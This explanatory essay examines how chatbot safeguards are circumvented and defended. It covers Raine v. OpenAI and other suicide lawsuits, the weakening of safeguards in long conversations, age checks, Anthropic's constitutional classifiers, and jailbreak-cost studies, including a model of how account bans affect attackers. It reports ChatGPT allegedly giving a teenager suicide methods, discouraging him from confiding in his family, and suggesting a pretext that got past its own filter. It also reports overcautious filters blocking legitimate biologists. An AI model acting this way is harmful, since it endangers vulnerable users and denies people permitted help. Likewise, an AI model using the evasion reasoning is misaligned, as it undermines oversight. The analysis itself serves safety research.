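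A company can see a jailbreak attempt without recognising it. The Mindgard prompt looked harmless, and a successful jailbreak is by definition one that the automated checks missed. Forums and outside researchers therefore remain useful to a company, provided somebody reads what the researchers send. Mindgard's report in May got an automated reply, and the public statement came only after the BBC called.

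A chatbot company can also patch a jailbreak for all its users at once. This weakens Schneier's argument that one smart child can write a program to let every other child past a filter. Widely shared jailbreaks are the easiest for the company to find, so people who write them face a choice that people who wrote programs to get past home filters didn't have. They can publish a prompt and risk losing it, or keep it among friends, as the Discord users tried to do, and help far fewer people.

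How much blocking a shared jailbreak helps depends on how quickly the company acts. If people use a jailbreak 1,000 times a day, they will have used it 2,000 times if the company blocks it after two days and 240,000 times if it takes 240 days. The longer delay is realistic for the early years. Shen and colleagues found five jailbreaks that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. A patch that users get around within a week is still useful if the next one follows promptly, because each new version of the jailbreak has to spread from the beginning and many casual users won't look for it.

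Finally, the company can close accounts, which gives users something to lose. The maker of a home filter couldn't take anything away from a teenager who switched it off. Bans work best against people who depend on their account or have paid for it, and less well against someone who can open another in a few minutes. They are also too severe for most people who try to get past a refusal. Going by the British survey, a company that banned everyone who had ever tried would lose about a quarter of its regular users, most of whom were curious, bored or looking for an answer. It makes more sense to reserve bans for people who keep seeking dangerous help, which requires the company to look at what they asked for as well as how they asked.

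None of these powers extends to another company's chatbot. The most effective of the early ChatGPT jailbreaks also worked more than 90% of the time on models from Google and several other developers. Today a user whom ChatGPT refuses can try a service with looser rules. In tests that Malwarebytes cites, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 relevant prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. Someone who wants such images in general doesn't need to get past OpenAI's filter.

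## Teenagers, companion chatbots and safeguards against self-harm

People who get past a chatbot's refusals usually want something the company would rather not provide. When the subject is suicide, they are also the people the safeguard is meant to protect. School web filters are also meant to protect the pupils who evade them, but those pupils rarely come to serious harm as a result.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or 1.2 million people, show signs of suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. Some of these users are teenagers. About 72% of teenagers have tried an AI companion, a chatbot people talk to as they might to a friend, according to Common Sense Media figures in the Los Angeles Times (2025).

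### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

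In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant within a few months, gave him detailed information about suicide methods, and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, which they say OpenAI built to flatter users, remember personal details and prolong conversations. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch the model a day before a Google event.

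The family's lawyers say OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Yet no safeguard ended a conversation or notified his parents. It isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI saw these scores while he was alive.

OpenAI responded on the day the family sued. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers had sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were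 and let through content they should have blocked.

In its defence, filed in November, OpenAI said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that he had found information elsewhere, including from another AI service.

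OpenAI also argued that Adam had got around its safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions. It attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In its terms of use, OpenAI prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of facts.

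Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The New York Times had reported in August that ChatGPT itself suggested to Adam the kind of excuse that got past the safeguard. If so, the word "circumvention" somewhat overstates how strong the safeguard was.

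Each side accuses the other of leaving things out. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

### The case now, and the states' suits

The Raine case is still pending. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine as one of the 12. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT was defective.

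More suits have followed. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April a federal judge refused to pause a separate case about two deaths, because the state proceedings wouldn't resolve all of its claims. In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

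State governments are suing too. In August 2025, California's attorney general and 44 others warned 12 companies that they would be held accountable for AI products that exposed children to harmful content. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

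OpenAI's defence in Raine could be less effective against the states' claims. A state's claim that a company misled the public depends largely on what the company said about its product. The state may not have to prove what caused a particular death, and it would matter less that a particular user had got around the safeguards.

### Why these safeguards are hard to design

A novelist writing about a suicide, a bereaved sister trying to understand how her brother died, and a public health student working on an essay may all ask a chatbot the same questions as someone in danger. Refusing all of them would fail many people with good reasons to ask, but if the chatbot accepts any plausible reason, anyone can invent one to get an answer.

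The Raines' lawyers say OpenAI made this worse by giving the model contradictory rules. The company told it to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. Assuming good intentions is sensible for most questions, and it spares people such as crime writers from having to explain themselves. But it is a poor rule for someone who has been talking about suicide for months, because his earlier messages are better evidence of his intentions than the reason he gives today.

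Many filters also check each message separately, so they can miss risk that builds up over time. The family's lawyers say that a photograph Adam uploaded just before his death scored 0% for self-harm risk, although his earlier messages made its meaning clear. At the peak, he and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages a day. Twenty flagged messages in a week at that rate would be fewer than one in 200, so each might look like a stray remark, even though anyone who read them together would be alarmed.

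Long use also gives a safeguard more chances to fail. According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times. Even if ChatGPT had a 99% chance of responding safely to each mention, and failures were independent, it would have had about an 88% chance of giving at least one unsafe response.

OpenAI didn't explain why its safeguards weaken, but Wei and colleagues' two explanations for jailbreaks suggest some likely reasons. If most refusal-training examples are short, the model may not have learned to refuse a request that comes hundreds of messages into a conversation. The model also tends to continue the pattern of a conversation, so a long stretch of warm agreement makes a refusal less likely. A user in distress could therefore weaken the safeguards without intending to.

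Tests that ask one question at a time miss failures that appear in longer conversations. According to the complaint, GPT-4o gave the right response to 100% of requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but to only 73.5% when the company later tested it in multi-turn conversations. The later test may also have used harder questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. An outside study of chatbots' answers about suicide, which Fortune (2025) covered the day the Raines sued, didn't include back-and-forth conversations either.

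OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep talking when someone mentions suicide and to point them to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. The family thinks it should have ended the conversation instead. A member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that users find being cut off jarring, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. A refusal could also feel like another rejection to someone who has told nobody else.

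But keeping someone talking helps only if the conversation is good. Ateev Mehrotra, one of the researchers behind the study in Fortune, noted that clinicians can hold patients against their will in an emergency, while chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by telling them to call a hotline. OpenAI said in August that it has human reviewers for users who plan to harm others and may report imminent threats to the police. It did not report self-harm cases, for privacy reasons. This is defensible, since a police visit can frighten someone who is already in crisis and make others afraid to confide. But it left the chatbot as the main safeguard in long conversations, where it has a known weakness.

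In OpenAI's tests of a GPT-5 update in late 2025, the share of acceptable responses about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, and the company put reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%, according to The Decoder. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries". A separate model writes these short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can consult them in later conversations. They address the problem of context more directly than a better classifier for single messages could.

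OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. OpenAI also wrote and scored the tests itself. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the safeguard's summaries, so it doesn't seem to make ChatGPT much worse for other users.

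### Character.AI and the end of open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI lets people talk to characters, many based on celebrities or fiction. Soon after its launch in 2022, it began blocking sexual content. Users petitioned the company to remove the filter, complaining that it also interrupted harmless romantic scenes. They also shared ways around it on forums. Most of these relied on euphemism or gradual escalation, and nobody seems to have measured how often they worked. Some users moved to rivals with looser rules.

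The filter's worst limitation, which had little to do with evasion, was that it could not stop a child from becoming attached to a character. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed a romantic and sexual attachment to one of its characters. A perfect filter on sexual content would have removed part of that relationship but left the attachment, because a character can matter more to a lonely child than anyone else without saying anything forbidden.

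In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, and limited them to two hours a day until then. It offered them more structured activities instead, including stories in which the user chooses between options. Disney had taken a similar approach with Toontown's menus two decades earlier.

Character.AI had less to lose from the decision than the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would, since the company said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. Like China's block on Instagram, the decision also took away something some users were attached to, though the weeks of notice may have made the loss easier for the teenagers. It is not known how many of them claimed to be adults or went to another service.

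### Checking age instead of content

To apply a rule for under-18s, a company has to know which users are under 18, and a teenager can enter a false birthday in seconds. Companies have therefore turned to age prediction, in which software estimates a user's age from their behaviour, and to identity checks, in which users show their face or a document.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses signals such as account age and the times of day when someone is active, and puts users in the more restricted teenage version when those signals are inconclusive. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults.

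Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system misses 12% of them and wrongly restricts 5% of adults (an invented but plausible rate). It would restrict 88 minors and 45 adults, and treat 12 minors as adults. About a third of users in the teenage version would be adults, some of whom would accept the restrictions rather than send a company their passport.

Estimating age from a face has similar limits. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six age-estimation programs and found that the average error on a set of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years in 2014. That is accurate enough to tell a 10-year-old from an adult, but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A company can require users to look at least 25, but then many adults under 25 have to show a document.

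Users also evade age checks. When Britain made pornography sites check ages in July 2025, the VPN company Proton reported that sign-ups there had risen by more than 1,400%, and some people passed face checks with images that weren't of them. A VPN works only if the rule differs between countries, so it would not defeat a check that a company applied worldwide, though a borrowed adult account would. OpenAI gives people who aren't logged in stronger protections, as it does for minors, so users can't avoid them just by logging out.

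Knowing a user's age protects the user only if the company acts on it. The Raines' lawyers say ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16, so an age check would have added no new information. The parental controls that OpenAI announced after the suit, which can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in distress, could have helped more if his parents had turned them on and the software had detected the danger. None of this helps adults, who are the subject of some of the other suits. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old to whom ChatGPT sent farewell messages on the morning he died.

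### Who is responsible when a user gets past a safeguard

Under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in reasonably foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue that ChatGPT is defective under both tests. OpenAI's claim that Adam misused ChatGPT therefore depends heavily on whether the company could have foreseen what he did.

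OpenAI's position here is weak. By the time Adam died, people had been publicly sharing ways to get past ChatGPT's refusals for more than two years. In a British survey, about a quarter of regular users said they had tried to get past one, often out of curiosity. A teenager in crisis who gives a false reason for a question is doing nothing unusual. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an AI-written summary of news reports, describes a 16-year-old in England who also got past the safeguards by giving a false reason.

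OpenAI has a better argument in a Florida case about a mass shooting than in Raine, where the family can point to hundreds of flagged messages. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the Florida gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A company can foresee that some users will get past a safeguard without being able to prevent it. American rules for child-resistant packaging accept this, since a package can pass if about 80% of the young children in a test fail to open it, though its makers can't blame the children who succeed. By that reasoning, a filter that a determined teenager can get past isn't automatically defective, and the family would need to show that OpenAI could reasonably have built a better one.

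The family's main evidence for this is that ChatGPT flatly refused to reproduce copyrighted books and song lyrics, so OpenAI knew how to build such a refusal. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because withholding a song lyric harms nobody, while ending a conversation with a suicidal person might be dangerous. But there were options short of ending the conversation, such as human review, an alert to a parent, or a refusal to discuss methods under any pretext once someone had disclosed an attempt. OpenAI's later improvements suggest that at least some of these are feasible, although a jury would have to decide whether they were in 2024.

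OpenAI's terms of use probably won't settle the matter. A 16-year-old can usually get out of a contract in California, and a term that forbids suicidal people to ask about suicide does little to stop them. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was too extraordinary for the maker to foresee. Otherwise, a user's own fault can reduce the damages without ending the claim. It is also morally difficult to say that these users accepted the risk, because accepting a risk normally means weighing it with some clarity, and the safeguard exists for people who may be unable to do that. OpenAI could reply that if no user is ever responsible for deceiving a chatbot, companies will have to treat everyone as a possible suicide risk, which would hurt users like the novelist and the bereaved sister.

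Causation is probably the family's hardest problem. They must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, though it need not be the only one. If he had been suicidal for years and found the same information elsewhere, the chatbot's answers may have changed little. OpenAI's 100 referrals to sources of help strengthen its case, but they also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and kept responding.

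The family also objects to much more than the information ChatGPT gave Adam. They say it validated his despair and discouraged him from confiding in them. The false excuse he gave for asking about methods would not explain those responses. A jury could accept everything OpenAI says about circumvention and still find that the rest of the conversations contributed to his death.

The closest ruling came in Garcia's case against Character.AI. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) overstates her ruling, since she treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She did not decide whether the design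 was defective, and no jury will, because Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026.

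## Classifiers for the most dangerous requests and what it costs to beat them

Companies can be much stricter about requests involving weapons that might kill thousands of people than about conversations on suicide, where refusing too readily can do harm. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for the most dangerous details about these weapons, and one attacker who obtained enough of them could do terrible damage. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore built their strongest filters for these requests, and outside testers have tried to measure how much work it takes to get past them.

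### How constitutional classifiers work

In February 2025 Anthropic described a filter that it calls constitutional classifiers. The name comes from a written "constitution", a list of rules from which the company produces training examples. There are four steps:

1. Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language for what the filter should allow and what it should block. The rules permit recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.
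2. Claude writes a large number of requests and answers to illustrate each category.
3. Anthropic translates these synthetic examples into other languages and rewrites some of them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. It trains one classifier to check what users type and another to check what the model writes. The training set also includes harmless requests from a contractor, which help to reduce false positives.

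Wei and colleagues had found that refusal training covers fewer kinds of input than a model can understand, and the third step addresses this gap. Synthetic examples also let Anthropic respond to a new kind of attack without waiting to collect real cases. It can adjust the rules, have Claude write new examples and retrain the classifiers.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could break a prototype filter. Participants received ten forbidden questions and had to find a single technique that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all of them in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power to run.

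Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%, which is a lot for a company that serves millions of people.

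For a week that February, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who got an answer to at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic accepted one of their techniques as universal and considered another borderline. The successful methods included role play and ways of disguising the text. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

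The 3,700 hours, nearly two years of full-time work, overstate the effort needed to break the classifiers. Hundreds of people were duplicating each other's work, and the winning team must have spent only a small part of the total.

In other ways the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't ban anyone for triggering them. The participants averaged nearly 900 chats each, and an ordinary account that tripped a weapons filter in even a tenth that many chats would be easy to notice.

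### The 2026 version

The first version checked requests and answers separately, so a user could set up a code in the request, and the coded answer would look harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company replaced its two classifiers in 2026 with one that reads each answer together with the request. In tests with human attackers, this cut the number of successful attempts by more than half, but it raised computing costs by 50%. The paper also credits the 2025 bug bounty with finding the universal jailbreak, although according to the original account it was found during the public demonstration.

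To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic added a first check called a probe, a simple classifier that reads Claude's activations, much as OpenAI's monitor does with OpenAI's own models. Claude computes these activations anyway, so running the probe takes almost no extra compute. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system then combines the results of both to decide whether to block.

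A false positive from the probe therefore leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive. Suppose the probe wrongly flags 5% of 1,000,000 harmless exchanges, and the second stage wrongly blocks 1% of those. The system would run the more compute-intensive second check 50,000 times and refuse 500 harmless requests, or 0.05%. The 5% and 1% are invented, but 0.05% is the refusal rate Anthropic measured over a month of harmless traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That was 87% lower than with the first version, and the extra computation fell to about 1%.

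The new version was also harder to beat. In 1,700 hours, testers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic thinks the probe helps because an attacker can manipulate what Claude writes more easily than its internal activations. The probe and the other classifier each caught things the other missed, as defence in depth requires. Because the probe draws on Claude's own processing, it may also narrow the gap between filter and model that the mathematical argument depends on.

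The 0.05% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or toxins, and the rate for biologists is probably much higher. A dangerous-biology filter will make its worst mistakes when it blocks people who work to prevent epidemics. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

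### From ten minutes to seven hours

Anthropic designed and scored all of those tests itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, has attacked the safeguards of most of the leading companies. One of its teams looks for universal jailbreaks and reports them to the developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on that team, compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes with a technique that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the second.

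The UK AI Security Institute published its results that December in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable* (2025) put the increase in time at roughly 40-fold. Every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

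Davies called time a rough metric. His colleagues had been breaking models for two years, so most people would presumably need far longer than seven hours, if they succeeded at all. But once experts have found a jailbreak, someone else might be able to copy it in a few seconds.

The improvement was also limited to subjects the companies had chosen to protect. With one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to get other kinds of harmful content. This helps explain why a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while users post screenshots of its new model saying something vile. The time needed to beat the latest models also varied by company, from 30 minutes to five hours.

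Davies found little evidence for some researchers' expectation that models would become harder to fool as they became more intelligent. In a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company, models that did better on a difficult science test were only slightly better at resisting attacks. Differences in ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. He attributed most of the gain in robustness to companies' investment in classifiers and special training. If he is right, greater ability alone won't make models robust, but companies can largely achieve robustness by investing in these defenses.

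He did not think the problem was nearly solved. Whenever the companies made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks, and he expected other determined attackers to do the same.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI tried to express robustness as a price. The researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, most adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. From hundreds of millions of possible combinations, they tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

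They ran these attacks on four companies' leading models in the summer of 2026, using 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and computer security. Half were technical questions reviewed by outside experts, and the other half were more openly malicious.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain and kept it if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried it on 24 more and kept it if it succeeded on at least half. They tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

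| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. Against Grok, about 6% of the random attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's.

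Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 average by dividing what they spent by the number of jailbreaks they found. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak, but wants to be sure it works reliably, would probably pay more. Timm and colleagues estimated that cost at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Neither range includes biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert had found ten in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. So even the cheapest model to break had one well-defended domain, much as Davies had described. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes the $58 attack as extracting harmful information in every domain, which seems to overstate the result.

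Nobody broke Fable 5 or Sol, so the $14,000 is an estimated minimum cost. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%, since at that rate the chance of 1,000 straight failures is about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Timm and colleagues converted a limit like this into dollars and were 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, finding it by their method would cost at least $14,200. A larger test with no successes would have produced a higher figure, so the $14,200 partly reflects how much testing they did. No test like this could show that a model can't be jailbroken, which was the demand in the Fable 5 shutdown.

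The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would actually cost. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, although they noted that these can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. So Fable 5 and Sol passed a minimum standard, and someone with a better method might break them for less than $14,000.

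The automatic grading was conservative. When people checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the grader had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failures as successes. However, the grader didn't check whether the answers were correct, and jailbreaks can make a model less competent. Anthropic had found that some of them cut a model's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to as low as 32%. That loss offers little protection now, because Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappeared as models became more capable.

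The test's biggest omission is probably false positives. It included only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Anthropic's near-total block on biology questions at Fable 5's launch may have helped the model in this comparison, but it also blocked legitimate questions from biologists.

### Why other studies disagree

None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, but Franco (2026) got 620 harmful answers from it in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco tested Fable 5 and an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. An uncensored model wrote the attacks. Five other models judged the answers, and Franco counted a jailbreak only when at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. The attacks tried on all three models succeeded 5.76% of the time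 against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1.

The two studies don't really conflict, because Franco counted single answers, whereas FAR.AI looked for one technique that worked on three quarters of a domain. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time produces plenty of harmful answers but is far from universal. Franco's requests also covered everything from insults and copyright infringement to malware. Against Fable 5, 21.7% of the attacks that sought misinformation succeeded, but only 0.28% of those about computer security, for which Anthropic had special classifiers. Franco also did not model the filters and monitoring around a finished product.

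Franco's results also suggest that a new model won't always be safer than the last. Simple persuasion in a single message worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1. Franco had switched to a newer attacking model between the two tests, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but he thinks the increase is real. Fable 5 did better partly because it returned nothing to 44% of the attempts. When it did reply, the strongest attack succeeded about as often as it did against Opus 4.8.

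In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from five companies in May for Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment. Single-message attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the range was 8% to 88%. The success rate rose from about 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 18% to 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They tested the models without the product's filters, and their attacks included attempts to elicit profanity and hate speech.

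In July Constantin reported that Cisco's researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline gave success rates of up to 88%, but that figure matches the highest rate in the May report, so it probably isn't a success rate for weapons questions. "Information about biological weapons" could also range from historical facts to a usable protocol. The finding is worrying, but it doesn't establish that someone could get reliable help with every step of making a weapon.

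Xin and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion because they added filters to the models they tested. One attack beat GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 97% of requests without a filter, but OpenAI's moderation filter detected it every time. Another attack beat the model on 54% of requests. The same filter missed 47% of that attack's attempts, while o3, used as a filter, missed only 1%. Studies of models without filters can therefore make attacks look much more dangerous than they would be in practice.

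Attackers who adapt do far better than you would expect from fixed tests. In *aiXamine* (2026), Gemini 3 scored about 95 out of 100 for resisting fixed jailbreaks but 20 against an attack that revised itself after each refusal.

Davies's and FAR.AI's results are the most relevant to whether a terrorist could get sustained help from Claude or ChatGPT, since both required a reusable technique in a dangerous domain. The other studies are better evidence on whether a persistent user can get a leading model to produce something it shouldn't, and such a user clearly can.

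### Repeated attempts and account bans

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, this formula gives the earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts, and 95% for 300. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts only delays someone who is free to keep trying. The attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a filter that makes each attempt ten times less likely to work makes the search ten times as long.

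By this formula, the 4.4% success rate in Anthropic's first automated test would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success after about 16 attempts. That estimate could be far off, because some of the 10,000 prompts may have worked nearly every time while most never worked. If so, resending a failed prompt would achieve nothing.

Detection changes the calculation much more. If every failed attempt has a probability *d* of getting the account banned, the chance of succeeding before the ban is *p*/(*p* + *d* − *pd*). The table shows the results when *p* is 1%.

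| Chance of a ban after each failure | Chance that one account succeeds | Average number of accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 50% | 2 |
| 5% | 17% | 6 |
| 10% | 9% | 11 |
| 20% | 5% | 21 |

An attacker who can open new accounts will still succeed eventually, after the same 100 attempts on average. If accounts cost $20 each, a 10% chance of a ban adds only about $200 to the search. Bans work much better in combination with a strong filter, because the number of accounts an attacker loses is roughly *d*/*p*. Anthropic's testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, even a 1% chance of a ban would cost the attacker about 2,000 accounts, and opening 2,000 accounts without attracting attention is a considerable project in itself. (An estimate based on a single success is very rough, and the vulnerability wasn't a universal jailbreak.)

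Most people who set off the filter are innocent, so a company can wait to ban an account until it has set off the filter many times. This spares a novelist who asks one odd question, but it is less fair to a virologist, who might trigger a biology classifier all day. Such users probably need some way to prove who they are.

Someone who wants to build a weapon also has to keep using a jailbreak after finding it. If each later request had a 5% chance of exposing him, the chance of getting through 50 requests unnoticed would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Contests and benchmarks stop once the jailbreak works, so they leave out the stage when a real attacker might be most exposed. They also don't account for companies patching the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about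 it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

There is some evidence that monitoring catches real misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Such announcements can't show how many attempts the company missed.

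### Going to a less protected model

An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead, or download a model and run it on his own computer. If any of these gives him the same help, the filters on the strongest models have burdened their legitimate users without protecting anyone. FAR.AI emphasizes this objection and argues that the safety of the whole field depends heavily on its weakest models.

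FAR.AI's own research illustrates the problem. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to write many of their harmful requests and to produce detailed sample answers about weapons for the grader.

Moving from one company to another takes time and creates more chances of detection. An attacker who tries four services has to avoid four sets of monitors, and may give up or settle for something less ambitious. This is more likely to deter an impulsive person than a patient one, and the added risk of detection depends on the weaker companies also looking for misuse.

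A better reply is that the weakest companies can catch up. FAR.AI found that every weakness it had exploited was of a known type that other companies already defended against. Grok's improvement in biology between two versions suggests that a developer who makes the effort can catch up quickly. This is a good reason to require a minimum standard of every company rather than let the best-protected ones relax while the others catch up.

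Filters on the strongest models also withhold help that the alternatives can't give. If Claude could guide a novice past a problem that no downloadable model can solve, then blocking Claude matters even though the other models are unprotected. But this advantage lasts only until a downloadable model can solve it too.

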